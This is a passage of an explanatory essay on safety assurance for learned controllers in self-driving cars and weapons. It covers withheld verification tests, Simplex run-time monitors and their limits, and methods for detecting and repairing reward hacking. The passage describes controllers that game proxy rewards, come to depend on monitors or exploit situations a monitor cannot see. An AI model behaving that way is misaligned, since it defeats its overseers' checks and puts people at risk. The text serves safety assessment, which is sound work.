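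A proxy can enter at the second stage. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it. This becomes a rule that the model may draw a box around a pedestrian at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what the requirements state a "semantic gap". They also warn that relying too much on one measure is likely to produce systems that pass their acceptance tests but behave in unintended ways.

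AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves proving this to the wider safety case. It also focuses on networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, where the controller generates its own data. It replaces the data sets with three plans, for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they work. This protects the second claim in the table, because the developers can't tune the controller to the verification tests.

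### A vehicle that failed the withheld tests

Imrie and colleagues tried their method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal. The intended penalties were 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 points for hitting the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
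|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests and the random verification tests but failed to meet two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage.

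The passes are also weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2 percent is compatible with a true success rate of about 57 percent. The second requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on each trip, but the teams checked the average across trips. Many trips could have exceeded 20 steps even though the average was 15.9.

Two formulas in the published example appear to contain slips. The reward formula subtracts a negative cost, so as printed it gives the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The formal requirements swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a crash at least 60 percent of the time. The results suggest that the software implemented both correctly, but an assessor who read only the test results would not have noticed either slip. That is a good reason to require developers to submit the reward function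 along with the test results.

### May this planner drive the wrong way?

A worked example could start with this claim about ReCogDrive-2B, a research planner trained on the NAVSIM score: *on mapped streets, the planner never sends the car more than 2 metres against the direction of its lane, unless it is passing an obstruction and has no other way round.* Without the exception, the car would have to wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry.

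The planner's higher NAVSIM score after reinforcement learning is no evidence for the claim, because the score gives direction no weight. Direct measurements are more useful, and Zhu and colleagues also checked direction with the newer version of the benchmark's rule. The trained planner averaged 0.982, where 1 means full compliance, so it lost marks in at least 1.8 percent of scenes. Each scene lasts four seconds, so this would happen about once every four minutes or more often if the scenes were typical of driving, but they are harder.

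There is also evidence that training made the planner worse. Its average fell from 0.993 before reinforcement learning to 0.982 after, so the average loss grew from 0.007 to 0.018. Zhu and colleagues also applied the newer NAVSIM score, which does penalise wrong-way driving, to the same plans. That score still rose from 0.834 to 0.854, because gains on other measures outweighed the loss, and a developer who quoted only that score would have missed the problem. NoRD, the counterexample from the earlier comparison, improved from 0.967 to 0.982, but neither planner comes close to "never".

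The claim therefore fails for ReCogDrive-2B. A developer could add direction to the reward, retrain the planner and install a monitor that rejects wrong-way paths. Even if the new planner then produced no wrong-way plans in 10,000 independent scenes, its true rate could, by the usual statistical bound, still be up to three in every 10,000, or about one every four hours of driving. The safety argument would then have to rely mostly on the monitor.

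Some doubt would remain even then. The test doesn't cover intersections, where a car can easily turn onto the wrong side of the road. The map may be out of date, or roadworks may have reversed a lane, and if the test and the monitor use the same map, its errors will affect both. Someone must also define "no other way round" precisely enough for software to check it. A safety case should list these doubts beside the claim, along with the company's plan for each.

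### How a run-time monitor works

The best-known design for a run-time monitor is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a way to try out new controllers safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but offers no guarantee of safety
- a trusted backup, which is simpler and can handle dangerous situations
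- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in control

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. Because the system keeps moving between checks, the monitor must switch slightly before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable states.

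Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop, so the backup can prevent a collision if the gap is larger than that. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the untrusted controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in between. By the next check, the car could have travelled about 2 metres and reached 20.2 m/s, from which it needs about 34 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup whenever the gap is less than about 36 metres. This rule works for any controller, however it was trained, as long as the car's brakes and sensors perform as assumed.

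ASTM F3269, an aviation standard first published in 2017, applies the same idea to aircraft. It describes how developers can use a complex function that they can't fully verify by surrounding it with monitors and backups that they can. This avoids some of the limits of proof, because engineers can check a short switching rule much more thoroughly than a large network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup in Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

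*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller stays in control permanently after a switch. A car that braked for a false alarm would then need someone to intervene. Newer designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable. The rule for returning control must also be verified, because a badly chosen one could make the system switch rapidly back and forth.

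### What a monitor misses

Like RSS, a monitor enforces only what its designers specified. The braking rule above would let a car drive on the wrong side of an empty road. If the monitor relies on the same cameras and detection software as the planner, it will miss any pedestrian the planner misses.

A controller trained with a monitor may come to depend on it. If the monitor corrects every dangerous command and the controller loses no reward when this happens, training does not discourage such commands. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training this way "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

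Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If a controller issues a dangerous command every 100 hours, one gets through every million hours on average. If another controller has learned to rely on the monitor and issues one every hour, one gets through every 10,000 hours. Both controllers might look equally safe in a short test with the monitor on.

Training without the monitor also has drawbacks. *FAITH* (2026) reports that performance fell when a controller did not train through its safety filter, because it had not adapted to the filter's corrections. Safety also fell slightly. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studied controllers that choose how long to wait between updates, where longer waits save communication. Disabling the safety shield and the penalty for triggering it cut a simulated quadcopter's average wait from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds. In another test, the shield overrode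 a pendulum's controller with a backup on 80.6 percent of steps.

It therefore seems best to train with the monitor, test in simulation both with and without it, and report how often it intervenes. Developers can also penalise each intervention during training, but the controller may then learn to exploit situations the monitor can't detect. A second monitor that takes no part in training would help reveal this.

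### Methods for detecting and repairing bad objectives

Researchers have also tried to find or fix flawed objectives automatically. One method, an evaluator stress test, changes something that shouldn't affect the quality of a behaviour and checks whether the score moves. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that 78.4 percent of the episodes the test flagged were real cases of reward hacking, and that the test caught 81.7 percent of such cases. But an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), reports the same figures for a different method, a combination of six detectors. Two methods are unlikely to match to a tenth of a percentage point on both measures, so the figures are weak evidence for stress tests until someone repeats the experiment.

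According to the earlier version, the researchers ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments: Atari games, simulated walking robots, grid mazes and three tasks built to provoke reward hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3 percent of them. These figures imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the clean episodes. If one episode in 1,000 involved hacking, as one might hope for a mature driving system, only about one alarm in 75 would be real. Some of the detectors also compare the proxy with the true objective, which nobody can write down for driving.

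Preference-based reward repair tries to correct the reward function instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare its runs with those of a reference policy, which need not be very good, and ask people which run in each pair is better.
3. Learn a correction to add to the original reward. The method tries to leave the reward alone where it already agreed with people, and otherwise to lower the reward for the worse run.
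4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The researchers tested reward repair in four simulations, including Pan and colleagues' highway merge, using three random seeds. They compared it with methods that learned a reward from scratch or corrected an existing one in other ways. Reward repair matched or beat all of these alternatives in every simulation, and its policies always outperformed the reference policy. In the traffic task, though, it never beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin.

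A program, rather than people, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. Real raters might all overlook the same danger, and random errors don't reproduce that. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the repaired reward also failed under longer training and the policy eventually got worse, so a repair that works for one length of training may not work for another.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, accept that the reward is flawed and try to limit the damage. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations a reference policy meets. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits this assumption. Compared with the reference policy, the new policy's true reward improves by at least

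r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(D − P²)

Here P is the improvement in the proxy, and D measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations. Suppose P = 2 and D = 8. If r is 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 1.8 − 0.87 = 0.93. If r is only 0.3, the bound is 0.6 − 1.91 = −1.31, so the true reward could fall by as much as 1.31 despite the same gain on the proxy. The method therefore stays closer to the reference policy when the proxy is less trustworthy.

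Liu and colleagues tested their method with five random seeds in each of five environments: the four simulations used for reward repair and a language-model task. It achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy, and its true returns were competitive. Their method trains for the worst case, so the first result is less surprising than the second. They had to choose r themselves, and used values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

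The guarantee covers only policies that never enter situations the reference policy avoided, and loopholes may well lie in those situations. Liu and colleagues left runs where policies did enter them out of the worst-case results and reported separately how often this happened.

Of these tests, the highway merge is the closest to a real car. Its controller receives 50 numbers describing the traffic and sets the acceleration of up to ten cars. The test has no cameras, pedestrians or school buses, and no enemy trying to exploit the controller. These methods could help developers find rewards that may be bad, but the tests are too unlike a real car or weapon to support a claim that its objective is sound.

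### What is different for weapons

Because a weapon's opponent adapts, the search for bad behaviour needs a team that plays the enemy and has time to learn how the weapon responds. Field data also go out of date faster, since a hundred successes against last year's decoys may be little evidence of how the weapon will perform against this year's.

An enemy can exploit the monitor itself. Suppose a monitor turns a combat drone away whenever another aircraft comes within 500 metres on a collision course. An enemy who discovers this can fly straight at the drone to make it break off its attack. Designers could allow closer passes in combat, but then the monitor would prevent fewer collisions.

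Representative data are scarce for military controllers. A robotaxi fleet can meet school buses every school day, but an air force may never have recorded a real fight against the aircraft its drone would face. Without such records, the drone's developers must guess the enemy's sensors and tactics when they build the simulator. Under AMLAS, developers should show that their data cover the conditions of use, which they can't do for an enemy their air force has never fought. The safety argument must therefore rely more on strict limits to where, when and against what the weapon may act.

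Secrecy makes independent review harder but not impossible. A separate government team with the right clearances could write a withheld verification plan and inspect the reward function. Outsiders would still have to trust its verdict, and the developers of a similar weapon might never learn of a fault found in one secret programme.

Finally, the backup may have no safe way to stop. A car can usually brake to a standstill, but a fixed-wing drone can circle only until its fuel runs out. If it needs 150 metres to turn, it must also start turning at least that far from a border it may not cross. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The design checks the backup during operation,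 so it does not require a proof in advance that the backup is always safe. However, preventing collisions within a group is much easier than dealing with an attack that has gone wrong.

A missile one second from its target may only be able to destroy itself or steer elsewhere, and both may be dangerous over a city. Switching off a gun that defends a ship could let an incoming missile through. The safety argument should therefore cover what the backup would do in each phase of an attack and whom that could harm. Where no safe backup exists, the commander has to accept that risk before launch.
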